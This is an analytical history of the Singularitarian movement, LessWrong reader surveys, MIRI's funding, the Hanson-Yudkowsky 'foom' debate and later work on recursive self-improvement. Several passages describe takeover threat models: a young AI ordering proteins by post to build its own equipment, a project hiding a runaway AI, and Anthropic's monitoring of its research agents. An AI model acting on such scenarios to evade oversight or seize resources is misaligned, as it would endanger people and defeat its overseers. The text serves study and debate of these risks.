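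Fox agreed that the essays had been very successful at bringing in researchers and organisers, but he thought the focus on rationality had been "a distraction" as a strategy for saving humanity from AI. In his view, the Institute recognised this in 2012, when it moved its rationality training to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). He had assumed that other people would find the Institute's website and be persuaded, as he had been, but he conceded in the comments that the rationality work had done a much better job of bringing in good people. Muehlhauser replied that the writing about AI had brought in many useful people, including Fox himself, but not enough of them. Fox's complaint still partly holds, because Yudkowsky could not spend the years he devoted to the essays on the technical problem.

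### Two months of silence about the singularity

When LessWrong opened in 2009, its readers were not allowed to discuss Friendly AI or the intelligence explosion, the main interest of its founder, Yudkowsky, who had announced a two-month ban on both topics. LessWrong Wiki's *Topic that must not be named* dates the end of the ban to April 2009 and records that members also joked about "The Institute that Must Not be Named".

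Yudkowsky admitted that he had recently written too much about the singularity and apologised to readers who had no interest in it. He wanted the new site to reach a wider audience. He also thought that the idea of Friendly AI could harm the people working towards it by draining their enthusiasm for smaller tasks. He found that the thought of building a Friendly AI made handing out flyers about rationality seem trivial, even to someone who believed the flyers might help bring it about and so had an extra reason to be enthusiastic.

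He was open about his ulterior motive. He thought he could serve it only by teaching rationality for its own sake and accepting that most of the people he taught would never join him. One reader replied that nobody can fully maximise two things at once, so any effort to recruit must detract from the teaching.

Both kinds of reader left other comments on *And Say No More of It*. One had arrived two months earlier for the singularity and begged Yudkowsky to bring the topic back. Another thought the singularity movement already had too much traction. Yudkowsky replied that the Institute might have to change its name someday, three years before Muehlhauser asked for suggestions for a new one. A later commenter wanted LessWrong to separate from the Institute altogether. Another wondered why no other cause was recruiting on the site, since Yudkowsky had repeatedly said that others were welcome.

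LessWrong survived the ban on discussing the singularity, so enough people wanted to read about other subjects to keep the site going. This is weak evidence, because the ban was short and everyone knew the subject would return.

### What the reader surveys found

The surveys of LessWrong's readers are better evidence. Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, ran the first one in 2009 and reported it in *Survey Results*. Of 166 respondents, 85 supported Yudkowsky's version of the singularity, 29 supported Hanson's, and 52, nearly a third, expressed no view. Only about half sided with Yudkowsky, even though these were the site's earliest readers and many had come with him from Overcoming Bias.

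*2011 Survey Results* and *2014 Survey Results* report on later, much larger surveys that also asked how people had found the site. One choice was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long story by Yudkowsky in which Harry uses scientific reasoning to study magic.

| Survey | Respondents | Median year for the singularity | Feared unfriendly AI most | Came through the Harry Potter story |
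|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 2067 | not reported | not yet written |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 2080 | 16.5% | 18.0% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 2090 | 16.2% | 25.6% |

The median date moved further away, from 58 years ahead in 2009 to 76 years ahead in 2014. The average respondent in 2011 was 27 and would be 96 in 2080, the median date given that year. A typical reader therefore did not expect the singularity soon, although a quarter of those who gave a date in 2011 chose 2050 or earlier.

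The question asked for the year that the singularity was equally likely to fall before or after, with instructions to leave the answer blank if you thought it would never happen. In 2014, 326 people (22 per cent) gave no year. We can't tell how many of them rejected the idea and how many skipped the question. One reader in 2011 put the chance of a singularity at slightly under 50 per cent and so had no correct way to answer, because no year would give even odds and a blank would mean "never". The question also did not specify which meaning of "singularity" to use.

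An earlier question mentioned the year 2100, which might have pulled people's guesses towards it. Yvain changed the order of the questions after 104 people had answered and found no significant difference between those who answered before and after the change.

In each of the four surveys from 2011 to 2014, an engineered pandemic was the catastrophe respondents most often named as their greatest fear, while between 13 and 17 per cent named unfriendly AI. One reader thought the 2011 result looked bad for the Singularity Institute, because more than a third of respondents had read at least three-quarters of Yudkowsky's main essays, known as the Sequences. Another replied that if 83.5 per cent had chosen AI, people would have called it groupthink.

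People could choose only one catastrophe, so the low figure excludes those who placed AI a close second as well as those who thought the danger was nonsense. The question also covered disasters that humanity might recover from, as a reader pointed out in 2012, and this probably favoured pandemics. Respondents to the 2014 survey gave MIRI's mission an average rating of 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. Most readers seem to have sympathised with the cause without putting it first.

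The answers about how people found the site are also limited evidence of what drew them in. In 2014, 385 respondents had come through the Harry Potter story, more than the 244 who feared AI most. But nearly a third had followed a link from elsewhere, which could have led to an essay about AI or one about procrastination. In 2011, *Common Sense Atheism* had sent more readers than any other blog, with 18 of the 134 people who named one. That fits Yudkowsky's hope of reaching the New Atheists' audience, though the number is small.

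### Whether the essays changed people's minds

If people came for rationality and learned to worry about AI, the most involved members should have worried more than newcomers. One reader tested this using 822 people's answers to the 2011 survey. The reader measured commitment by combining three things: time in the community, how much of the Sequences a person had read, and karma (the points members receive when others approve of their posts). More committed people were more likely to name unfriendly AI as the worst danger. They were also more likely to give a year for the singularity, and expected it sooner.

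This could also happen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 30 of every 200 newcomers already put AI first. If half of those 30 stay but only a fifth of the other 170 do, the remaining group has 15 people who put AI first and 34 who don't. The share who put AI first has roughly doubled, from 15 to 31 per cent, because the others were more likely to leave.

The 2014 survey offers some evidence that the essays persuaded people. Approval of MIRI's mission had a correlation of 0.26 with belief in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Many worlds has little to do with AI or living forever, but Yudkowsky had argued for it at length in the Sequences. Approval had almost the same correlation, 0.29, with how likely respondents thought it was that someone alive at the time would reach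 the age of 1,000. That correlation alone might suggest that hopes of immortality had attracted them to MIRI, but Yudkowsky's influence is the simplest explanation of why all these opinions went together.

The influence was modest, since a correlation of 0.29 means that one answer accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the other. The posts people named as their favourites were also mostly about other subjects. Of the ten with at least five votes each, only one, *That Alien Message*, was mainly about what a superintelligence could do. The others included essays on evolution, politics and belief.

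All these surveys relied on volunteers, who were probably more attached to the site than other readers, and they missed people who had already left. In 2011, Yvain could confirm that only 519 of the 1,090 respondents had ever posted. None of the surveys included a question about why people had come. In 2014, at least a quarter had come through fiction, and only about a sixth feared AI most. In 2009, about half had agreed with Yudkowsky on the singularity. As a rough guess, the singularity attracted between a sixth and a half of LessWrong's readers in those years.

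Its share of the money was probably larger. At least three-quarters of those who answered the question in 2014 had given nothing to MIRI or CFAR. Yet the average gift among all 1,011 of them was $512, so together they reported giving about

1,011 × $512 ≈ $518,000

A small minority must have given nearly all of the money. Yudkowsky had said he needed to recruit only a fraction of the rationalists, and that seems to have been enough, at least for fundraising.

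### The Summits as outreach and income

The Singularity Summits appealed more directly to people already interested in the future. The Institute began them at Stanford in 2006 with Kurzweil and Thiel, and later took them to San Francisco, San Jose and New York. According to *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong reader's study of the Institute's tax filings, the 2010 Summit was said to be the largest yet, and recordings of the talks had reached hundreds of thousands of viewers.

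Many of those viewers learned little about the Institute's own concern. Fox complained that speakers talked about whatever technology interested them, and that even the Institute's representatives often strayed from the intelligence explosion into rationality or scientific method. In 2009, for example, Yudkowsky spoke about cognitive biases and giant risks, and Ben Goertzel about virtual pets and robot children. Karnofsky (2011), a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, told the Institute that many impressive people spoke at the Summits but few explicitly endorsed its mission. The Institute's representatives answered by naming Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. They said Tallinn had spent several days searching the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal to the Institute's ideas, and had become a donor when he could not find one.

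The Summit cost a lot to run, so one reader in the discussion about the Institute's name was misleading in defending it as the source of much of the Institute's revenue. It was free until 2008, when the Institute began to charge for tickets and take sponsors, and it first produced a surplus in 2010. By then it supplied all of the Institute's income from programmes, but the Institute depended mainly on gifts. Its representatives told Karnofsky in February 2011 that the Summit was only slightly profitable. They had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, and $250,000 of it, between 36 and 50 per cent, came from Thiel.

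A few rich people provided most of the money, which surprised the reader who studied the filings and had expected many small donors. In 2007, three of them gave a total of $323,000. The Summits helped the Institute more by bringing it to the attention of such people than by selling tickets. We can't be sure why each of them gave, but Thiel had helped found a conference about the singularity, and it is hard to believe that the subject played no part in his decision.

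The Summits and the writing on rationality also reached some of the same people. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* thanked Ethan Dickinson, a volunteer who transcribed videos of that year's Summit. Dickinson had discovered rationality through the Harry Potter story, and his interest had grown over several years. A Summit talk on rationality had moved him to tears, and he now felt he was using all his imagination to understand the singularity. This was what Yudkowsky had hoped for in 2009, although the Institute naturally chose a success for its newsletter.

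In the same issue, Muehlhauser wrote that the Institute had spent twelve years largely on "movement-building". He thought it now had enough supporters and potential researchers to concentrate on research.

### Careers, prizes and effective altruism

The next large source of money and recruits was effective altruism. In 2011, Karnofsky told the Institute that he agreed with many of its most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI could threaten human existence. But he doubted that the Institute had the right team or approach, and did not recommend it to donors. He later helped found Open Philanthropy, the field's best-known funder, which is now called Coefficient Giving. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a late 2025 article on a news site that Coefficient Giving funds, reports that the funder has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working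 on the risks of advanced AI.

LessWrong and effective altruism also shared members. In 2014, 28 per cent of the survey's respondents called themselves effective altruists. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, reports that 31 per cent of respondents to a 2014 survey of effective altruists had first heard of the movement through LessWrong. That figure comes from Wikipedia, and the respondents were again volunteers, but it suggests that LessWrong was an important route into effective altruism, though not the main one.

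In a 2024 paper, Princeton researcher Shazeda Ahmed and several colleagues studied how people concerned about AI safety later formed a community with its own ways of deciding what is true. They analysed four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They argued that these activities reinforce one another because they both produce knowledge and bring in people who will use it.

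The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who worries about the ethics of the technology, joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows debates on the forums and chooses a career in AI. The student starts with an ordinary concern about doing good and reads about the intelligence explosion later. The paper describes such routes but doesn't count how many people take each one, so it can show that newcomers no longer need to start with the singularity, but not how many still do.

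LessWrong's own surveys have become less useful for this purpose. According to Longterm Wiki, about 3,000 people answered in 2016 and 558 in 2023. Readers still run the survey, but *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2025) makes clear that it is no longer official, so a smaller response does not prove that the readership has shrunk.

Training programmes give a better idea of recent growth. Applications to MATS, which pairs people early in their careers with experienced safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. That is an average of 2.7 times a year, and MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

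The idea of an intelligence explosion can't explain most of this increase. Good's argument was sixty years old by 2025, and most of the Sequences had been online for more than fifteen years. But ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, and it let many people who would once have dismissed powerful AI as science fiction try a fairly capable system themselves. Donors were also paying for training, and AI companies and non-profits were hiring, so a student could apply because the work looked important or because it looked like a good career.

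The older writing has influenced the field's early members more than its later ones. Transformer reports that many of today's most prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's essays or his Harry Potter story with helping them decide to join. The researchers who now train newcomers are therefore more likely than the newcomers to have come to the field through his writing.

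## Whether the beliefs changed when the words did

In June 2008, Yudkowsky published a blog post called "Optimization and the Singularity". Five years later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reprinted it as "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion" in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects his long argument with Robin Hanson. The link to the original post still contains "singularity". The foreword mentions minor updates and corrections, and the new title was a minor change because by 2008 Yudkowsky meant Good's feedback loop by either term.

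The vocabulary changed so much that someone who entered AI safety in 2025 to work on alignment had probably never heard the term "seed AI", but they might still believe much of what the first Singularitarians believed.

### What the new words mean

| Early term | Later term | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity | Intelligence explosion, superintelligence | People now name the process and its result separately. Neither name implies a date or an unknowable future. |
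| Seed AI | Recursive self-improvement | A seed AI was a program that rewrites its own code. Recursive self-improvement is a process, and it can also run through a company whose AI systems help to build their successors. |
| Hard takeoff, "foom" | Takeoff speed | A claim that the change would be sudden became a question about how long it would take. |
| Friendly AI | Alignment | The aim was once a single benevolent superintelligence. It is now to make any AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. |

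The term "seed AI" disappeared slowly. Hanson used it to summarize Yudkowsky's position in December 2008, and the publisher's description of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* still used it in 2014. In their debate, Yudkowsky told Hanson that recursive self-improvement meant an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that by September 2026 several companies were working on recursive self-improvement, which now meant an AI system that can improve itself with little or no human help. An AI that runs experiments for training its successor meets this definition without changing its own code. The belief in recursive self-improvement has become easier to confirm, partly because the term now covers more.

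Takeoff became a matter of degree. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group guide to Bostrom's book, gives his three categories. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Yudkowsky had said in 2008 that a "foom" lasting two years, which Bostrom would have called moderate, would still support his argument.

The change from Friendly AI to alignment lowered the standard of safety. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could modify itself a billion times with a guarantee that its values would stay the same. AI companies instead train, test and monitor systems that they only partly understand. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. A monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000. This monitoring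 is sensible, but it would be unnecessary if Anthropic had the guarantee Yudkowsky wanted.

### What the belief lost and what it kept

In 2008, Yudkowsky's argument began with what people stood to lose if someone built an AI carelessly, and paradise was no longer part of it. A reader could accept this argument without wanting to live forever. Yudkowsky himself still hoped for a wonderful future, and he and Hanson agreed that people should have themselves frozen when they die.

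Nanotechnology also lost its old role as the rival danger that set the deadline in the plan of 2000. In the 2008 debate, it was mainly a tool for an AI that already existed. Yudkowsky suggested that such an AI might order a few proteins by post and use them to start building its own equipment. Hanson thought this was an extreme level of ability to expect from a week-old machine that had done nothing else noticeable.

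The belief that a small team would write the decisive program lasted longer. In 2008 Yudkowsky still thought that a good design mattered far more than a large store of knowledge, and that a small group of programmers could teach the program enough to get it started. But by 2016, as the AI researcher Toby Walsh noted, most of the improvement in deep learning had come from larger networks and more data. A few companies may still make the decisive advance, but they need data centres and billions of dollars. The belief gave way to evidence about how AI works, at least three years after the Institute had changed its name.

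The beliefs in a feedback loop, a short transition and extreme stakes did not change. During the debate, Yudkowsky recalled his old question about what happens when computers do the research on faster computers. He now found it "horrifyingly naive" as a description of how progress works, and he had given up the arithmetic of the halving series. But he still believed that the future contains a feedback loop that the past does not.

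### The 2008 debate

Yudkowsky and Hanson had disagreed about the loop since 1996, but only in short exchanges. In November and December 2008, they argued about it for weeks on the blog they shared. Yudkowsky had to defend the belief to Hanson, an economist who knew it well and had a rival theory of growth.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the best ones to itself until it is productive enough to take over most industries. He then described the nearest real case, Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computers. Engelbart's team invented the mouse and showed working hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of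 builders and users. He asked why a small group with a self-improving AI should do any better.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had left the most important part of the process alone, because the same human brains still did the inventing. He compared this to a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows in a straight line, to $20 after two years and $30 after three. If the owner buys more bonds with it, the total grows exponentially. In his equations, the first case is

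y = m × t

and the second is

dy/dt = m × y

where y is the return so far, t is time and m is a constant. People had already achieved roughly exponential progress with brains that stayed the same. An AI that improved its own thinking would be reinvesting at a deeper level, so he expected its progress to follow a steeper curve.

Yudkowsky did not think reinvestment always works. If programmers run an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, on its own code, it speeds itself up once and then has nothing left to improve. He thought a self-improving AI would likewise either stall or go "foom". Steady progress at a human pace would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he considered very unlikely.

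He used evolution as evidence that returns would not diminish too soon. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have a similar overall anatomy, but humans build civilizations. He concluded that natural selection had not run into steeply diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. Hanson said he had yet to understand this argument. He accepted that evolution had left room for improvement, but did not think this showed how quickly anyone could find many improvements. He wrote that someone can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

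Hanson also tried to quantify the claim. He guessed that for an unimportant AI to become able to take over the world in a week, its abilities would have to double about sixty times. Few AI researchers or economists expected this. Dozens of factors usually speed one another up in an economy, yet it still grows at an ordinary exponential rate. Yudkowsky replied that the week was not essential. He imagined some years of work to reach a critical point, then a hundredfold to millionfold improvement before the AI had nanotechnology. When Yudkowsky allowed two years for the "foom", Hanson pointed out that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could stay secret that long.

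Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed just as much about where the growth would happen. Hanson expected improvements to spread through trade, so the whole economy would speed up together. Yudkowsky thought AIs with different designs would find it hard to exchange what they had learned, and that the gains would stay inside one system.

Yudkowsky also named outcomes that would count against him. He predicted that programmers would not be able to push an AI smoothly to the level of a very clever human, and then somewhat beyond, without an intelligence explosion. He thought it possible but unlikely that they could reach average human ability this way with huge amounts of hardware, and he agreed that this would count somewhat against him. Large language models developed in much this way, with researchers rather than the models doing most of the improving, and ability rising fairly steadily as the models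 grew. He was therefore partly wrong about the approach to human level, though this does not settle what happens once AI systems take over the research.

### Whether Bostrom kept the old view of history

*Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much larger public in 2014. Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" because of its utopian associations, but Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that he kept some of the assumptions behind the term. They study what people have to believe about history before they can predict that AI will transform society. One such belief is that technology will keep following the same curve. They trace it to the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal production kept doubling and later predicted that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025.

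Instead of such curves, Bostrom used surveys that asked AI experts when they expected machines to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. Fisher and Severini think this only hid the problem. Ideas about the singularity were common among people who worked on AI, so they probably influenced the experts' dates, and the surveys made the result look scientific. About 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run, and people who thought the question was silly were less likely to answer.

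This is a fair criticism of the surveys, but Bostrom had made much of it himself. He warned about small samples and selection bias, and wrote that the surveys "do not let us draw any strong conclusion". He wrote that it may be reasonable to see a "fairly sizeable chance" of human-level AI by mid-century, and some chance that it would come much later. This is weaker than the conclusion Fisher and Severini attribute to him, that it was likely by mid-century. He also thought the experts were too sure that it would come this century, which suggests that he had not simply adopted the enthusiasts' dates.

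In the surveys, people at a conference on artificial general intelligence, the group most likely to be enthusiastic, gave 2040 as the year by which human-level AI had an even chance of arriving, while the hundred most-cited AI researchers gave 2050. Leaving out the enthusiasts moves the date by about ten years, too little to change Bostrom's argument. The comparison cannot correct for sceptics in every group who ignored the survey.

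Bostrom stayed much closer to the Singularitarians on what would happen after human-level AI. The most-cited researchers gave a 5 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within two years, and a 50 per cent chance that it would follow within thirty. Bostrom thought a quick transition more likely than they did, and wrote that progress was likely to "swoosh right by" human level. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, notes that Bostrom followed Yudkowsky in placing the village idiot and Einstein close together on the scale of possible minds, so that an AI would need little time to pass from one to the other.

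An important Singularitarian assumption survived in the book, but Bostrom argued for it openly and did not take it from the surveys. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* describes the book as a response to ideas he had met two decades earlier as a transhumanist. That history explains why he took the assumption seriously, but it doesn't show whether his argument for it is sound.

He expressed the argument as a simple relation:

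rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At some point, which Bostrom called the crossover, most of the effort comes from the AI itself. After that, each improvement increases the effort available for the next one.

*Superintelligence 6* illustrates how far away the crossover could be. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches. They save 0.05 per cent of their time, so Google's next improvement arrives very slightly sooner. A project gets a strong feedback loop only when it supplies a large share of what it needs. The guide's author did not find Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff convincing.

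In the discussion below the guide, a reader questioned another of Bostrom's reasons, his suggestion that a new human-level AI might suddenly gain a great deal by reading the whole internet. The reader asked why the AI wouldn't have read most of it already, while it was still learning to read. This was a good prediction, because language models learned from enormous amounts of online text long before they could do a researcher's job, which largely used up that source of sudden progress.

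### The condition for an explosion

Hanson had complained that nobody could say how strong the loop would be. Economists' models of research reduce much of the question to one number. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research doubles. Software efficiency here means how much work AI systems can do on a fixed set of chips. (In the earlier arithmetic about the halving series, *r* was the growth in difficulty, which is a different quantity.)

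To double efficiency, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. If AI systems do all the research, they also work twice as fast after each doubling. The time each doubling takes, compared with the last, is

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

When *r* is above 1, this is less than one and progress speeds up. When *r* is below 1, progress slows down, even though AI systems are doing all the work. The last column of the table assumes that the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

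| *r* | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | about 3 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | about 27 years |

Yudkowsky was right that progress at a constant rate is a special case, since it requires *r* to equal 1. But the choice between stalling and "foom" is much less stark over ten doublings than over infinitely many. Any value of *r* between about 0.84 and 1.36 would produce the thousandfold gain in two and a half to ten years. People would find that very fast, but they would have time to notice it.

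An *r* above 1 is also not enough for a takeoff in days. At an *r* of 1.2, the ten doublings that make software about a thousand times as efficient take about six times as long as the first doubling alone. To finish all ten in a week, the software would have to complete the first in about a day.

The model assumes that *r* stays the same, although it will presumably fall as software approaches its limits. It also assumes that researchers who are twice as fast make twice as much progress. But AI researchers need to run experiments as well as have ideas, and experiments require chips. If the number of chips is fixed, thousands of brilliant AI researchers may spend much of their time waiting for results.

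### Two critics of runaway growth

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected machines to surpass humans within thirty or forty years, so he cannot be accused of thinking that AI would never amount to much. He doubted only that its intelligence would run away. A system could go on improving itself forever without getting very far, he pointed out, if each improvement were half the size of the last:

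1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

Such a system never exceeds twice its original intelligence. This refutes the claim that endless self-improvement must lead to an explosion. However, the assumption is much harsher than *r* = 0.7, under which efficiency still eventually passes every level. Determining which assumption is closer to the truth requires measurements.

Walsh thought one of his strongest arguments was that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it. Deep learning had produced systems that recognized speech, but people had made every improvement to deep learning themselves. This was true in 2016, but AI systems now write code and run experiments for the companies that train them.

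He also asked why human intelligence should be the tipping point, since it is only one point on a scale that runs from cockroaches upwards. One practical answer is that humans currently do the research, so an AI has to be about as good at research as they are before it can replace them. Walsh replied that humans may not be clever enough to build such a machine, and that even a superhuman one might not be clever enough to start a runaway process.

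The philosopher David Thorstad made a related case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He thinks the claim that intelligence will undergo rapid, sustained growth is extraordinary, and that its supporters have not provided the evidence it needs. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and one slow step can hold up a whole process. Economists have found much the same in other fields. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every thirteen years.

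Thorstad is right to demand evidence, but the growing difficulty of research alone does not rule out an explosion. Difficulty rises in every row of the table, including the one where progress accelerates. In the economists' best-known example, computer chips, the industry now needs more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years. Research effort has therefore doubled about four times while density has doubled about twenty times, which gives an *r* of about 5. Software may have a much lower value, and faster thinking does not build chip factories. Even so, a critic has to show that ideas get harder to find quickly enough to cancel the gains.

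Sceptics also make mistakes when they extrapolate. Theodore Modis, one of Kurzweil's most persistent critics, argued that growth always levels off along an S-shaped curve. Fisher and Severini report that he fitted such a curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to settle at around 72 per cent. Internet use in the United States has since passed 90 per cent.

### AI systems that do AI research

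In 2025, Tom Davidson and his co-authors updated the early belief for the age of large language models in papers for the research organisation Forethought. They estimated *r* for AI software and concluded that it could well be above 1. They put the chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one at about 60 per cent, and more than ten years at about 20 per cent. They kept Good's loop and a short transition, but replaced the certainty of the early writings with probabilities that other researchers can dispute.

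*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, stays closer to the original story. AI systems take over the programming and then the research at a leading company, and superintelligence arrives within about a year. Depending on what people decide, humanity either dies out or enters an age of abundance. A reader of SL4 would have recognized nearly all of this except the setting, a large company in a race with China rather than a small institute hoping to save the world.

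Anthropic, which is running part of the loop, released the first detailed public figures on it in September 2026. It said that its AI, Claude, had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to Mint, Claude "leads" a piece of work when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a human supervises. The next level is full autonomy, which Claude had not reached in any area the company measured.

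These figures show that AI systems do a substantial part of AI development, which Walsh had seen no sign of ten years earlier. But their share of the work does not measure how much faster research has become. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would take 74 per cent as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with much of the rest, so the real gain could be larger. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast. The formula for *r* assumes that AI does all the research, so it does not yet apply.

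Other measurements have been moving in the same direction. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an experiment on difficult decisions about what to do next in real research. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The article also reports that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. Doubling times would shorten at the start of an intelligence explosion, but they would also shorten if companies spent much more on chips and staff, as they have.

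Yudkowsky had expected the real explosion to begin when an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers. Anthropic's figures do not show that Claude has reached that point, since people still set its tasks and supervise the work. A system that can carry out most of a project may be unable to come up with the new idea behind it, a distinction close to Walsh's.

Anthropic treats full recursive self-improvement as a serious possibility. The Decoder reports that in one of the company's scenarios, only the supply of computing power limits the pace. Anthropic is very unsure whether anyone could keep such systems aligned, and fears that rare faults could compound from one generation to the next. Yudkowsky raised the same worry with Bostrom in 1998.

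In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenge the idea of a short transition. They expect AI to transform society as electricity did, over decades, because people and organisations take a long time to change how they work. If they are right, hospitals, courts and factories would take years to reorganise around the first superintelligence, and the early Singularitarians were badly wrong to expect the world to change within days of its arrival.

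That is a strong argument about the economy, but a weaker one about losing control of AI. An AI company can let its systems do more of its research without waiting for hospitals to change. The danger that worried Yudkowsky in 2008 could therefore arise inside one laboratory while most people outside it were still learning to use earlier models.
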